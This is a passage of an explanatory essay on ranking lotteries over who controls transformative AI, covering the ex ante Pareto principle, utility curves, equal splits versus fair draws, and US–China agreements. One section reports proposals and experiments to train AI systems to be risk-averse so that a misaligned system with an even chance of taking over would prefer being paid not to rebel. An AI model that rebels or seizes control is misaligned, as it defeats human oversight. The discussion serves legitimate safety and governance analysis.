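# Ranking lotteries over the control of transformative AI: the ex ante Pareto principle and egalitarian criteria

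## The question and how a lottery over control is written down

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence powerful enough to change the world economy and the balance of power about as deeply as the industrial revolution did. Nobody yet knows who will control it. Companies in the United States and China are competing to build the most advanced systems. One country or firm may end up far ahead, several may end up roughly level, or they may agree to share what the technology yields. Any policy that governments choose beforehand, including doing nothing, makes some of these outcomes more likely and others less likely. Each policy therefore amounts to a lottery over control, which is a list of possible divisions of control with a probability for each. To choose between policies on their merits, someone has to rank these lotteries by some standard.

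*Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) illustrates the problem with a worked case. The essay is from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In the example, the United States and China each hold 10 units of resources, and each has an even chance of gaining a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one party to take control of nearly everything. The winner of this contest would hold 10,000 units and the loser would hold 1. They could instead sign an agreement that guarantees each of them 5,000. The contest gives each side 5,000.5 units on average, almost the same as the agreement. But Forethought assumes that each power cares about the order of magnitude of what it holds, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that assumption, the contest is exactly as good for either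 side as a guaranteed 100 units, so the agreement is far better for both.

Both powers would therefore sign if they trusted the agreement to hold. The case is harder when their own interests don't clearly favour signing. Suppose each side considers the contest exactly as good for itself as the agreement. The contest is still certain to leave a single winner and the agreement is certain to leave two powers, and people disagree about whether that difference matters if neither side minds it. Or suppose the agreement costs so much to police that both sides would slightly prefer the contest. An outsider who dislikes concentrated power might still want them to sign, but would have to explain why the two sides' judgement of their own prospects should not decide the matter.

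### Shares, utilities and expected utilities

A party's control share is the fraction of advanced AI's power, or of the resources it yields, that the party directs. A state of the world is one way the uncertainty could fully resolve, such as "the United States wins the contest". A full description of a lottery over control lists the possible states, their probabilities and every party's share in each state.

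Half of everything may be worth much more to a party than half as much as everything, so a party's share doesn't determine how good an outcome is for it. Economists therefore use utility, a number for how good an outcome is for one party. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses fruit to explain how to construct such numbers. Suppose someone likes bananas most, strawberries less and coconuts least. If a banana has utility 1 and a coconut has utility 0, the utility of a strawberry is the probability *s* at which this person is indifferent between a strawberry for sure and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. Similarly, if winning everything has utility 1 and losing everything has utility 0, the utility of a half share is the probability *p* at which the party is indifferent between a half share for sure and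 a gamble in which it wins everything with probability *p* and loses everything otherwise.

For the powers in Forethought's example, that chance is about 92 percent, because the logarithm of 5,000 lies about 92 percent of the way from the logarithm of 1 to the logarithm of 10,000. For a party that valued every additional unit equally, it would be 50 percent. The powers value the contest exactly as much as a guaranteed 100 units, which is called the contest's certainty equivalent.

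The expected utility of a gamble is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

expected utility = *p*₁*u*₁ + *p*₂*u*₂ + … ,

where *p*₁ is the probability of the first state and *u*₁ the party's utility in it. An even chance of 1 or 0 has expected utility 0.5. Because the scale itself comes from choices between gambles, a party that satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory (a small set of consistency conditions on preferences) prefers one gamble to another exactly when its expected utility is higher. Its attitude to risk is already inside the numbers, so nobody should subtract anything further on its behalf because a gamble is risky.

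Comparing two parties' utilities requires an extra assumption. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that the endpoints of a utility scale are arbitrary, since multiplying all of one party's utilities by a positive constant and adding another constant gives a new scale that represents the same preferences. So a 0.5 for one party and a 0.5 for another need not be equal benefits. Fleurbaey (2009), in *Assessing risky social situations*, assumes that utilities are comparable between people and that expected utility correctly measures each person's interest before the risk resolves. The same assumption holds for the options below, but it is open to dispute. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, discuss at length the economist Amartya Sen's objection that numbers derived from choices among gambles may not measure welfare at all.

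Judging an option ex ante means judging it before anyone knows which state is actual, and judging it ex post means judging the outcome in each state once that state is known. An even contest for total control is equal ex ante, because each side has an expected utility of 0.5, but as unequal as possible ex post, because one side ends with 1 and the other with 0.

When there is no risk, the least controversial way to compare outcomes is the Pareto principle. In its weak form, one outcome is better than another if every party has higher utility in it, so 0.5 for each of two parties is better than 0.45 for each. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn 2016) applies this idea when it calls an outcome inefficient if some other possible outcome is Pareto superior to it, as happens when rivals waste resources or forgo gains from cooperation. The strong form also covers cases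 where some parties gain and the rest are unaffected, so it ranks 1 for one party and 0.5 for the other above 0.5 for both. *Fair management of social risk* (Fleurbaey and Zuber 2016) adopts only the weak form, to leave room for the maximin rule, which judges an outcome by its worst-off party and is therefore indifferent between those two outcomes. Neither form ranks 1 for one party and 0 for the other against 0.5 for both, because each outcome is better for one party and worse for the other.

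### Five options for two parties

Most of the difficulties arise with just two parties, A and B, and a fair coin. The coin stands for whatever decides who controls transformative AI, such as a research breakthrough or a war. In each pair of numbers, the first is A's utility and the second is B's.

| Option | Heads (probability ½) | Tails (probability ½) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure equal split | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 |
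| Fair draw | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Fixed winner | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| Shared fate | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 |
| Costly equal split | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 | 0.45, 0.45 |

The sure equal split is an agreement that both sides keep. Its utility is stipulated to be 0.5, meaning that each party is indifferent between its guaranteed share and an even chance at everything. That share is half if utility is proportional to the share of control. For the powers in Forethought's example, it would be only 100 units out of 10,000, and a half share would have a utility of 0.92. Fixing the utility at 0.5 removes the parties' risk aversion from the comparison, so any remaining reason to prefer the split to the fair draw has to come from how the outcomes are distributed.

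In the fair draw, one party takes everything, and each party is equally likely to win. This could be a contest at even odds or a deliberate coin toss. With the fixed winner, A takes everything however the coin lands, as it would if its lead were already too large to challenge. The costly equal split is an agreement that reduces each party's utility by a tenth, for example through spending on inspectors and enforcement or through growth that both sides forgo.

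In the case of shared fate, two parties cannot both have total control, but they can both have a utility of 1 if the gains are large enough to give each all it wants. Both can have 0 if things go badly enough. An example would be a joint project that either succeeds for everyone or ruins everyone.

Bostrom and colleagues distinguish two ways a transition to advanced AI might change the distribution of wealth and influence. Concentration makes the distribution more unequal, while permutation weakens the link between who has the most now and who has the most later. The fixed winner and the fair draw are equally concentrated, since under both, one party has everything in every state. If A is the stronger party today, the fixed winner keeps the present ranking, and the fair draw has a one-half chance of reversing it.

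Under the fair draw, A gets 1 with probability ½ and 0 with probability ½. A gets exactly the same under shared fate, and B's position is also the same under both options. Neither party could therefore distinguish the two options by its own prospects alone. In the terms of *Fairness and risk attitudes* (Bradley and Stefánsson, 2023), a social prospect assigns each person an individual prospect, which gives that person's outcome in every state, and assigns each state a social outcome, which gives every person's outcome in that state. The fair draw and shared fate have identical individual prospects but no social outcome in common.

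Many lotteries between these two extremes give each party the same individual prospects. Let *q* be the probability that both parties get 1. Since each party gets 1 half the time, A alone gets it with probability ½ − *q*, B alone with probability ½ − *q*, and neither with probability *q*. Any *q* from 0 to ½ is possible. The fair draw has *q* = 0, shared fate has *q* = ½, and tossing a separate coin for each party gives *q* = ¼. The joint table is necessary because each party's odds alone don't determine *q*, or the chance that one party gets everything while the other gets nothing.

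People who face such gambles respond to the difference. In *Disentangling Risk and Other-Regarding Preferences*, Feldman and López Vargas (2023) had pairs of participants choose between safer and riskier payments. In one set of choices, both members of a pair received the same amount in each state. In another, one did well when the other did badly, though the chooser's own risk stayed the same. Participants chose the safe option over 50 percent more often when the payments were opposed. This result reflects what people want when small sums are at stake in a laboratory, and it does not settle which lottery is better. But it does show that a description containing only personal odds omits something many people care about. *An Inequality Measure for Stochastic Allocations* includes this consideration in its formula through a term for the correlation between persons, which allows a preference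 for what the paper calls "shared destiny".

### Choices in drawing up the table

Behind the two rows and two columns of numbers stand decisions about what to include, and each of them can change the ranking.

The parties in the Forethought example are two states. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) also uses states, modelling the race as a series of strategic interactions between the United States and China. Forethought notes that its reasoning could apply equally to companies, coalitions or individuals. The choice of parties matters because equality between groups differs from equality between people. If A has four members and B has one, an equal split between A and B gives B's only member half of the total and each member of A an eighth, provided A divides its half equally. The split is less equal still if a small ruling group inside A keeps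 A's share. Using states as the rows of the table also means assuming that a state has interests and that its government's preferences are a fair guide to them.

Bostrom and colleagues give a reason to include everyone alive. Developing superintelligence, by which they mean AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive abilities in all areas, carries some risk of destroying humanity, and that risk falls on people who have no part in the project. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. She has a stake in every option, so a table with rows only for the two leading powers leaves out someone the choice affects. People not yet born also have a stake. Fleurbaey works with a fixed population that includes future generations wherever a decision affects them.

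AI systems are the hardest case. Bostrom and colleagues think some digital minds may have interests that matter morally, and note that such minds could be easy to copy in vast numbers. If they count as parties, the number of rows may depend on which state occurs, in which case a framework with a fixed population cannot describe the lottery. One could give rows only to the systems that would exist in every state, but that would leave out most of the minds the question is about.

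The next decision is whether the parties are dividing wealth or power. The two often go together, but utility can depend on the size of a party's share in quite different ways. With wealth, going from nothing to a little may matter most. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a state so rich that a tenth of a percent of its national income would give everybody on Earth an excellent quality of life. For a person who mainly wants that, a tiny share already has a utility close to 1. A tiny share of power may be worth almost nothing, for instance a tenth of a percent of the votes in a body that decides by majority. But for some forms of power, the first portion also matters most. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that most people would much rather be sure of power over one life, their own, than have a 10 percent chance of power over ten lives and a 90 percent chance of none.

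Wealth can also turn into power over time. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* describes an economy in which the gap between a leader and a follower keeps widening until the follower can hardly contest the leader's position. Deployment brings in data that improves the systems, and profits pay for more infrastructure, so the process does not depend on self-improving AI. A division of resources that looks equal on the day of signing could then end in something close to the fixed winner. The table should therefore list the shares that parties eventually hold, or at least give the date it refers to. Some things may not be divisible as property. Forethought considers the possibility that a public body administers future resources collectively, in which case the parties would share votes and influence.

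If the options differ in how likely they make catastrophe, it needs a separate state. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, putting more into speed raises a firm's chance of reaching artificial general intelligence first but leaves less for safety, and the risk of catastrophe rises when the industry's resources are divided among more firms. A contest for control therefore differs from a fair draw, because competing can raise the risk of catastrophe. Suppose that the contest ends in catastrophe with probability 0.1, leaving both parties with 0, and that otherwise each wins half the time. Each party's expected utility then falls from 0.5 to 0.45, which is also what each gets under the costly equal split.

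Even that figure is based on the assumption that extinction is no worse for a party than losing to its rival. If a party would rather lose than die, catastrophe should have a value below 0. If that value is −1, the contest is worth 0.35 to each side. Some people would add a further penalty for any disaster that strikes everyone at once. Fleurbaey suspects that this intuition comes from concern for later generations whose existence the disaster would prevent, and he proposes including those generations in the population.

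The parties may also care about each other's shares. Fleurbaey's utilities cover only a person's own situation, so any concern about inequality enters when the evaluator compares the options. Fleurbaey and Zuber allow for utilities that depend on the whole allocation. Suppose A dislikes seeing B left with nothing and therefore values its own victory at 0.8. The fair draw is then worth 0.4 to A while shared fate is still worth 0.5, so A's own utilities now distinguish the two options. If A instead enjoyed B's defeat, the numbers would shift the other way. Including such feelings can lead to double counting, because an evaluator may mark an unequal outcome down once for being unequal and again because the parties dislike the inequality. The utilities for the five options follow Fleurbaey's approach and exclude the parties' feelings about each other.

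### Where the question comes from

The classic works of welfare economics barely dealt with uncertainty. Mongin and Pivato observe that the field's two fundamental theorems assume that producers and consumers know exactly what they are trading. This changed with the economist John Harsanyi, who proposed in *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953) that a judgement about the distribution of income is impartial if the person making it does not know which position in society will be theirs and treats every position as equally likely. Such a person faces a lottery and, by expected utility theory, will favour the distribution with the highest average utility. In 1955, Harsanyi reached a similar conclusion through a theorem that derives the summing of utilities from conditions on how individuals and society rank lotteries.

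Diamond (1967) answered in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* with the two options called the fair draw and the fixed winner above. He objected that adding up utilities treats them as equally good. Mongin and Pivato note that Robert Strotz had used much the same example some years earlier. Economists and philosophers later found that the ideal of equality has two versions under risk, one concerned with people's prospects and the other with how they end up.

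Bostrom and colleagues applied this way of thinking to superintelligence in a paper that first appeared in 2016 and was revised in 2018. They compared the uncertainty about when and where advanced AI will arrive, and who will build it, to the philosopher John Rawls's "veil of ignorance", behind which people choose principles for society without knowing their own place in it. They used the comparison to support policy aims such as sharing benefits widely. In 2026, Forethought applied the idea to agreements between great powers, but cautioned that the veil here is only partial. Harsanyi's observer might turn out to be anyone, whereas the United States and China know who they are and don't know only how the contest between them would end.

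## What the ex ante Pareto principle can and cannot rank

Each party can calculate its expected utility under every lottery without knowing who would win. The ex ante Pareto principle ranks one lottery above another when every party has higher expected utility under the first. The principle is hard to dispute because it never weighs one party's gain against another's loss, but for the same reason it cannot rank two lotteries when the parties disagree about which is better. Economists use several versions, which differ mainly in how they treat indifferent parties.

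### The versions of the principle

Under the weak version, option X is better than option Y if every party has higher expected utility under X. The strong version has two parts. If every party's expected utility is at least as high under X as under Y, then X is at least as good as Y. If, in addition, some party's expected utility is higher under X, then X is better. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) uses the first part on its own, under the name Standard Pareto.

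The first part also implies a rule called Pareto indifference. If every party has the same expected utility under X and Y, each option is at least as good as the other, so the two are equally good. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) describes the rule as a constraint on a social planner, who must be indifferent between two lotteries whenever every individual is. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) accepts this rule but rejects the second part of the strong version, because of cases in which everyone except a sociopath is indifferent. The strong version would make society share the sociopath's preference, while Pareto indifference lets society have the opposite one.

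The five options form ten pairs, and the versions of the principle rank them as follows.

| Comparison | Weak version | Strong version |
|---|---|---|
| Sure equal split, fair draw and shared fate against one another (3 pairs) | No ranking | Equally good |
| Any of those three against the costly equal split (3 pairs) | The costly split is worse | The costly split is worse |
| Fixed winner against any other option (4 pairs) | No ranking | No ranking |

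Having no ranking is different from a tie. If the fixed winner were exactly as good as both the sure equal split and the costly equal split, the two splits would have to be equally good, but both parties prefer the sure one. The principle therefore leaves the fixed winner unranked against the splits, and some other criterion has to rank it. The strong version does make the sure equal split and the fair draw equally good, so an evaluator who accepts it cannot prefer the split on the grounds that its outcomes are more equal.

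Accepting only the weak version gives that evaluator less freedom than the table suggests. Suppose enforcing the split leaves each party with 0.499 instead of 0.5. Both have higher expected utility in the fair draw, so by the weak version the draw is better than the split. The same holds at any figure below 0.5. Anyone who prefers the sure equal split must accept that any loss, however small, reverses that preference. Most economists assume that rankings are continuous, which rules out such reversals. The same argument works in the other direction if the winner's prize is slightly reduced, so with continuity even the weak version implies that the split and the draw are equally good.

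Restricting the options to which the principle applies keeps the question open more effectively. Fleurbaey and Zuber propose "Pareto for equal risk", which covers only options that leave all parties equally well off in every state. It ranks the sure equal split, shared fate and the costly equal split against one another but does not apply to the fair draw or the fixed winner. One of their reasons for the restriction is that, under the unrestricted principle, an evaluator must ignore how the parties' fortunes are correlated, which is the only difference between the fair draw and shared fate. They also consider a slightly wider version that also covers outcomes without risk, whether equal or not. The comparisons that follow use the unrestricted principle.

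### Equal and unequal outcomes, case by case

Whether the principle can compare a guaranteed equal outcome with an unequal one depends on what the parties know about their places in the unequal one.

If everybody knows who will win, the principle usually gives no ranking. B objects to moving from the sure equal split to a certain win for A, however small B's loss. If B fell only to 0.499 while A rose to 1, the principle would still not rank the two options. It cannot weigh A's large gain against B's tiny loss, because that would require a common scale for their utilities.

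A could remove the objection by transferring some of its winnings to B. Suppose that A then has 0.9 and B has 0.6. Both have more than 0.5, so the principle ranks this unequal outcome above the equal split. The transfer has to be part of the option being ranked, not merely something A could make. There also have to be more resources to divide. If utility is proportional to resources, 0.9 and 0.6 require one and a half times what the equal split distributes, which might be available if a single project led by A produced far more than two separate ones.

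In this case the principle ranks the unequal option higher, and it would still do so if A had 0.99 and B had 0.51. But this ranking applies only to the two options being compared. If the same project could give each party 0.75, A would prefer 0.9 and B would prefer 0.75, so the principle would not rank those two options. An unequal arrangement can therefore look well supported simply because nobody has listed a more equal way of dividing the same gains.

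The remaining case is a draw whose winner nobody knows. The parties have identical prospects, even though their outcomes will be as unequal as possible, so they can agree about which option is better. Which option they prefer depends on how their utility rises with their share of control.

### The condition for an equal split

Suppose *n* parties have the same utility curve, and let *u*(*x*) be the utility of a share *x*. Under an equal split, each party gets the share 1/*n* for certain, with utility *u*(1/*n*). Under a fair draw, each party wins everything with probability 1/*n* and gets nothing with probability 1 − 1/*n*. Every party therefore prefers the equal split when

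*u*(1/*n*) > *u*(1)/*n* + (1 − 1/*n*)*u*(0).

If the inequality is reversed, every party prefers the draw, and if the two sides are equal, every party is indifferent. Setting *u*(0) = 0 and *u*(1) = 1 reduces the condition to *u*(1/*n*) > 1/*n*, so the equal split is better when a party would need more than a 1/*n* chance of winning everything to gamble its equal share.

The next table applies the condition to three simple curves.

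| Utility of a share *x* | Half share (draw worth 0.5) | Tenth share (draw worth 0.1) | Option that all parties prefer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square root, √*x* | 0.71 | 0.32 | Equal split |
| Linear, *x* | 0.5 | 0.1 | Neither |
| Squared, *x*² | 0.25 | 0.01 | Draw |

The square-root curve is concave, meaning that each additional unit of control adds less utility than the one before. A concave curve always lies above the straight line between its endpoints, so the equal split always gives each party more expected utility than the gamble. Forethought derives this from Jensen's inequality, a general result about concave functions, and shows that it holds even when the loser keeps something. In its example, one party will have 100 units and the other 25, with even chances of each. With square-root utility, the gamble is worth 7.5 to each party. Splitting the 125 units equally gives each 62.5 for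 certain, which is worth about 7.9.

Concavity guarantees the result, but the condition depends on only one point on the curve between the two ends. Suppose a party can do nothing with less than 40 percent of control but gets a utility of 0.9 from half. Its curve isn't concave, since it stays flat and then rises steeply. Two such parties would prefer an equal split, because 0.9 is more than the 0.5 they would expect from a draw. Ten of them would prefer a draw, because a tenth of control is useless to each. So the number of parties can change which option they all prefer, even when the curve stays the same.

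Some popular utility curves also fall to minus infinity at zero. A party with logarithmic utility, for example, would accept any guaranteed share, however small, to avoid any chance of getting nothing. In the contest between the United States and China, Forethought avoids this problem by leaving the loser with 1 unit.

### Why the curve matters

Ranking the split and the draw would be easier if it required only the fact that each party prefers more control to less, and not knowledge of the curve. Some lotteries can be ranked from the agents' preference orders alone. *Efficiency in Random Resource Allocation and Social Choice* (Echenique, Root and Sandomirskiy, 2022) gives an example with three agents and six outcomes. Switching from any outcome to another makes at least one agent worse off, so the Pareto principle ranks none of the six above another. Yet it can rank lotteries over them. One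 lottery gives each agent an equal chance of its first, third or fifth choice, and another gives each an equal chance of its second, fourth or sixth. All three agents prefer the first lottery, whatever utilities they attach to their choices.

The draw and the equal split cannot be compared in this way. The split gives each party its second choice for certain, while the draw gives it either its first choice or its last. Someone who knows only how each party ranks these outcomes can't tell which is better.

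For the same reason, parties with different curves may disagree. If A has the square-root curve and B has the squared one, A values half of control at 0.71 and prefers the split, while B values it at 0.25 and prefers the draw. The principle then doesn't rank the two options, even though each party has an equal chance of winning the draw.

Two parties with different utility curves can also both prefer a less equal arrangement. Forethought imagines that Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if the total is large and 10 if it is small, with even chances of each. Annie's utility is linear and Bob's is logarithmic. They agree that Bob will pay Annie 30 units if the total is large and that Annie will pay Bob 8 if it is small. Annie's expected utility rises from 55 to 66 and Bob's from 1.5 to about 1.55. The deal replaces equal holdings in both states with 130 units for Annie and 70 for Bob if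 the total is large, and 2 for Annie and 18 for Bob if it is small. The Pareto principle still ranks the deal higher, because Bob wants protection against the bad state and Annie is willing to provide it in exchange for more in the good state.

### After the draw

Suppose that both parties have the square-root curve, so both prefer the equal split before the coin lands. If it lands heads, A wins everything, and the choice is then between a fixed winner and the equal split. Moving to the equal split would reduce A's utility from 1 to 0.71 and raise B's from 0 to 0.71. The parties now prefer different options, so the principle no longer ranks the two.

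Forethought compares such agreements to insurance against lightning. Before the storm, the homeowner and the insurer can both improve their prospects, but once lightning has struck the house, no deal suits them both. Parties can also stop agreeing about a deal they have already made. If A and B sign an equal split and A later discovers that it would have won, A will prefer to break the agreement and B to keep it. The Pareto principle then cannot rank keeping the agreement above breaking it. The case for keeping it has to rest on something else, such as the value of honouring promises or an enforcement system that the parties set up while they still agreed.

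Tossing a coin between two efficient outcomes can therefore be wasteful. Neither "A takes everything" nor "B takes everything" can be changed without making someone worse off. Echenique and colleagues call a lottery over such outcomes ex post efficient. Before the toss, though, both parties may prefer some other option, as they do here with the square-root curve. Before settling a dispute over control with a coin toss, a negotiator should check whether both sides would prefer an outcome in between.

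### Which curve fits control

Bostrom and colleagues believe that for most people the utility of power flattens fairly quickly. In their comparison of one life for certain with a one-in-ten chance of ten, both options give power over one life on average. Preferring the first means that

*u*(1) > 0.1*u*(10) + 0.9*u*(0),

where the numbers in brackets are now numbers of lives. This is the condition for an equal split among ten parties. Ten people could each run their own life, or they could hold a draw in which one of them ends up running all ten.

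The preference seems very plausible, though Bostrom and colleagues offer it as a judgement, not a survey result. It is less clear what it implies about larger amounts of power. The one life is the person's own, and losing control over it may be uniquely bad. Someone could feel strongly about that loss and still value power over a billion lives a thousand times as much as power over a million. Bostrom and colleagues reasonably conclude only that people should keep at least a decent degree of control over their own lives and immediate circumstances.

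That conclusion supports a guaranteed minimum more directly than an equal division. Suppose each of two parties has a utility that rises steeply from 0 to 0.6 over the first tenth of control and then in a straight line to 1. An equal split gives each party about 0.78, while a draw for everything gives each an expected 0.5. But the parties could also guarantee each other a tenth and hold a draw for the remaining eight tenths, which would leave the winner with 0.9 of control and the loser with 0.1. Because the curve is straight between those two points, each party's expected utility is again about 0.78. The Pareto principle ranks both arrangements above a draw for everything, and its strong version ranks them as equally good, although the draw with a guaranteed minimum is sure to leave one party dominant.

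For wealth, there is more reason to think the curve keeps flattening. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* argues that a logarithmic scale, like the one Forethought assumes for the two powers, is often better for large quantities of resources. A party that values resources on such a scale gains little from taking everything and has a great deal to lose.

Other parties may have utility that grows in proportion to their resources. A government that wants to fill as many galaxies as possible with its own culture gets twice as much of what it wants from twice as many galaxies. Private tastes can also be linear. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that people might want to collect galaxies like stamps, and observes that billionaires give barely a larger fraction of their wealth to charity than the middle class does. A party with linear utility values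 half of everything exactly as much as an even chance of getting everything or nothing.

Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) argues that such aims could dominate in a very rich world even among people who also have ordinary needs. People quickly satisfy their limited wants, and their remaining wants then determine how they value additional resources. In the paper's example, 10 billion people share resources worth $100 trillion. Each person gets utility of √*x* from *x* dollars of basic goods and 0.025 from every dollar spent on simulations of themselves. They also get 5 × 10⁻¹² from every dollar anyone spends on a good that everybody values, such as new civilisations of flourishing people.

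With these numbers, basic goods are the better purchase only for the first $400. A person with an equal share of $10,000 who spends nothing on the common good has a utility of √400 + 0.025 × 9,600 = 260. A one-in-10-billion chance of owning everything has an expected utility of 250. The equal split is still better for everyone, but only by 4 percent, all of which comes from basic goods. The case for sharing is therefore much weaker than it would be with the square-root curve alone.

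The case becomes stronger if people can act together. Each could spend $100 on basic goods and put the other $9,900 towards the good that all of them value. Each person's utility would then be √100 + 5 × 10⁻¹² × 99 trillion, or 505, about twice the value of the draw. A sole owner would spend nothing on the common good, because simulations are worth far more to one person acting alone. Parties with linear aims can therefore have a good reason to share control, but that reason comes from acting together and depends on some way of making everyone contribute. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, makes the more general point that rivals for power may each expect to do better by compromising than in a winner-takes-all fight.

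There may also be a selection effect. Forethought expects people whose utility flattens as their resources grow to trade most of those resources away, because they are less willing to take risks for large rewards. People whose utility is nearly linear would then hold most of the resources.

Utility may even rise faster than the share. If a party needs a majority of votes to achieve anything, half of them may be worth almost nothing to it. Two such parties would both prefer a coin toss for total control to a permanent deadlock. But half the votes can also block a majority, so a party that mainly wants to prevent things may value half the votes almost as much as all of them. The shape of the utility curve therefore depends on the institutions in which the parties hold power as well as on what they want.

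### When training sets the curve

If AI systems count as parties, developers might be able to choose their curves. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems so that additional resources quickly lose their value for them. The aim is to make it possible to pay a system with the wrong goals not to rebel. A system with linear utility and an even chance of taking over would have to receive more than half of the universe's resources before it preferred to cooperate. Forethought instead recommends the curve

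*u*(*w*) = 1 − e^(−0.01*w*),

where *w* is the system's wealth in dollars. This curve levels off so early that the system would rather have a 51 percent chance of about $394 than a 50 percent chance of taking over everything. Half of the world's resources would have a utility of practically 1 for it, against 0.5 for an even chance at everything, so it would strongly prefer an equal split to a draw.

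Developers don't appear to have produced this curve by default. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a guaranteed number of tokens and an even chance of 20 tokens or none. The guaranteed amount that a model valued as highly as the gamble rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which the researchers class as risk-neutral. Most of the newest models tested behaved similarly, though Claude Opus 5 was more cautious. Mikaelson and colleagues warn that choices between stylised bets may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

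Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried to train Forethought's curve into four open models. They wrote a first-person description of a risk-averse character and trained each model to behave as if that description were always in its instructions. When they changed the format of the test questions, the best versions of two Qwen models chose the option that ranks highest under the curve 90 and 95 percent of the time, compared with 46 to 57 percent for models trained directly on the original format. On two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger Gemma model became too cautious. The Gemma models' caution about money carried over well to computing time but only weakly to choices about saving lives. Training can evidently change a model's curve for money, but these results don't show that the same curve would apply to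 control over the world.

If such training worked, the ranking of a split against a draw would depend partly on what the developer chose. Training every AI party to have a flat curve would make the equal split better for all of them, and training them to have a steeply rising one would make the draw better. The Pareto principle takes the parties' preferences as given, so it treats a preference that someone installed to obtain a particular ranking like any other.

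### Counting diminishing returns twice

Anyone who adds a concern for equality to the Pareto principle has to avoid counting the same consideration twice. With the square-root curve, half of control has a utility of 0.71 because the second half adds less than the first. The figure therefore already reflects that extra control matters more to a party that has little. This accounts for the 0.21 difference in average utility between the equal split (0.71) and the draw (0.5).

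Now suppose an evaluator takes the square root of each party's utility before averaging, on the grounds that additional control matters less to a party that already has a lot. The split rises to 0.84 and the draw stays at 0.5, which increases the difference to 0.34. But each party's utility is already the square root of its share of control, so the evaluator has counted the same fact twice and is averaging the fourth roots of the shares.

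A second adjustment can be legitimate, but it needs a separate reason. Inequality aversion is the view that it is better for utilities themselves to be more equal, and someone who holds it may well give extra weight to the worse-off party. Comparing the sure equal split with the fair draw separates this reason from the declining value of control, which can't justify a preference between those two options.

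The opposite mistake is to read too much into the curve. Mikaelson and colleagues describe a woman who chooses a small certain sum over a small chance of a much larger one. She may have no use for a large sum, or she may dislike risk, and both explanations produce the same curve. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* makes a similar point about a system for which the step from $10 to $11 adds more utility than the step from $1,000 to $1,001. This means only that the system prefers an even chance of $11 or $1,000 to an even chance of $10 or $1,001, not that it will work less hard for a dollar when it is rich.

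Fleurbaey and Zuber separate the two explanations by giving each person a measure of well-being and a further function for that person's attitude to risk. Suppose well-being is proportional to the share of control and the function for risk is a square root. The party then gets half of the possible benefit from half of control, but behaves as if that share were worth 0.71. An evaluator who measures benefits by well-being would start from 0.5 and could add a concern for inequality without counting anything twice.

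Relying on the parties' attitudes to risk can also have odd effects on distribution. Suppose A has the square-root curve, B has the linear one, and each holds half of control. A little more control then raises A's utility at a rate of 0.71 and B's at a rate of 1. Someone who added up the two utilities would therefore shift some control from A to B because A is more cautious. Fleurbaey and Zuber object to this consequence of adding up utilities derived from choices among gambles. The Pareto principle avoids the problem because it uses only the order in which each party ranks the options, regardless of the party's reasons.

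### One objection among billions

Two parties can often reach agreement, but billions of people almost never can. Suppose an agreement to share control improves the prospects of everyone alive except one person, whose expected utility falls by 0.001. The Pareto principle then doesn't rank the agreement above the contest, however much everyone else would gain. It doesn't rank the contest above the agreement either, because everyone else has worse prospects in the contest.

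Unanimity among 8 billion people is fragile. Even if each person independently had only a one-in-8-billion chance of being worse off under an agreement, the chance that nobody would be worse off is only about 37 percent. If one person in a million were worse off, 8,000 people would object. Real policies leave far more people than that worse off, including some who own shares in the leading company, some who belong to the government that expects to win, and a few who would enjoy the gamble.

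The principle will therefore often rank an agreement if only the United States and China are counted as parties, but it ranks almost nothing if everyone affected is counted.

Agreements that need everyone's signature have a similar problem. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, from Forethought, considers a contract under which people pay for a common good only if everyone who values it signs. If one person refuses, even by mistake, nobody pays. A refusal here does more damage than an objection to a ranking, which only leaves the question open, because the refusal keeps the existing situation in place. Requiring only 90 percent of signatures stops one person from blocking the contract, but each person may then hope that enough others will sign without them.

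Compensation can sometimes restore unanimity. If the one person who would lose 0.001 receives slightly more than that in compensation, everyone is better off and the principle ranks the agreement higher. But the agreement's designers have to find out who would lose and by how much, and anyone who expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate their loss. Forethought notes that any party to a deal with many parties can threaten to hold out for better terms. Among states, the party most likely to do so is one that expects to win the contest and sees little reason to settle for an equal share.

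## When the parties' odds or beliefs differ

A power that expects to win the contest may refuse an equal share but accept a larger one. Forethought calculates how much larger by varying the odds in its example of the United States and China. Let *p* be the chance that the United States wins, which both powers agree on for now. Utility is the base-10 logarithm of a power's units, so the winner's 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and the loser's single unit has a utility of 0.

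### What each side would accept

The contest has expected utility 4*p* for the United States and 4(1 − *p*) for China. A guaranteed amount *r* has utility log₁₀ *r*, so the United States is indifferent between the contest and a guarantee when log₁₀ *r* = 4*p*. Solving for *r* gives each side's certainty equivalent:

United States: 10^(4*p*)  China: 10^(4(1 − *p*))

Each power accepts any guarantee above its own figure. Whatever remains of the 10,000 units after both have received their minimum is the surplus from a deal:

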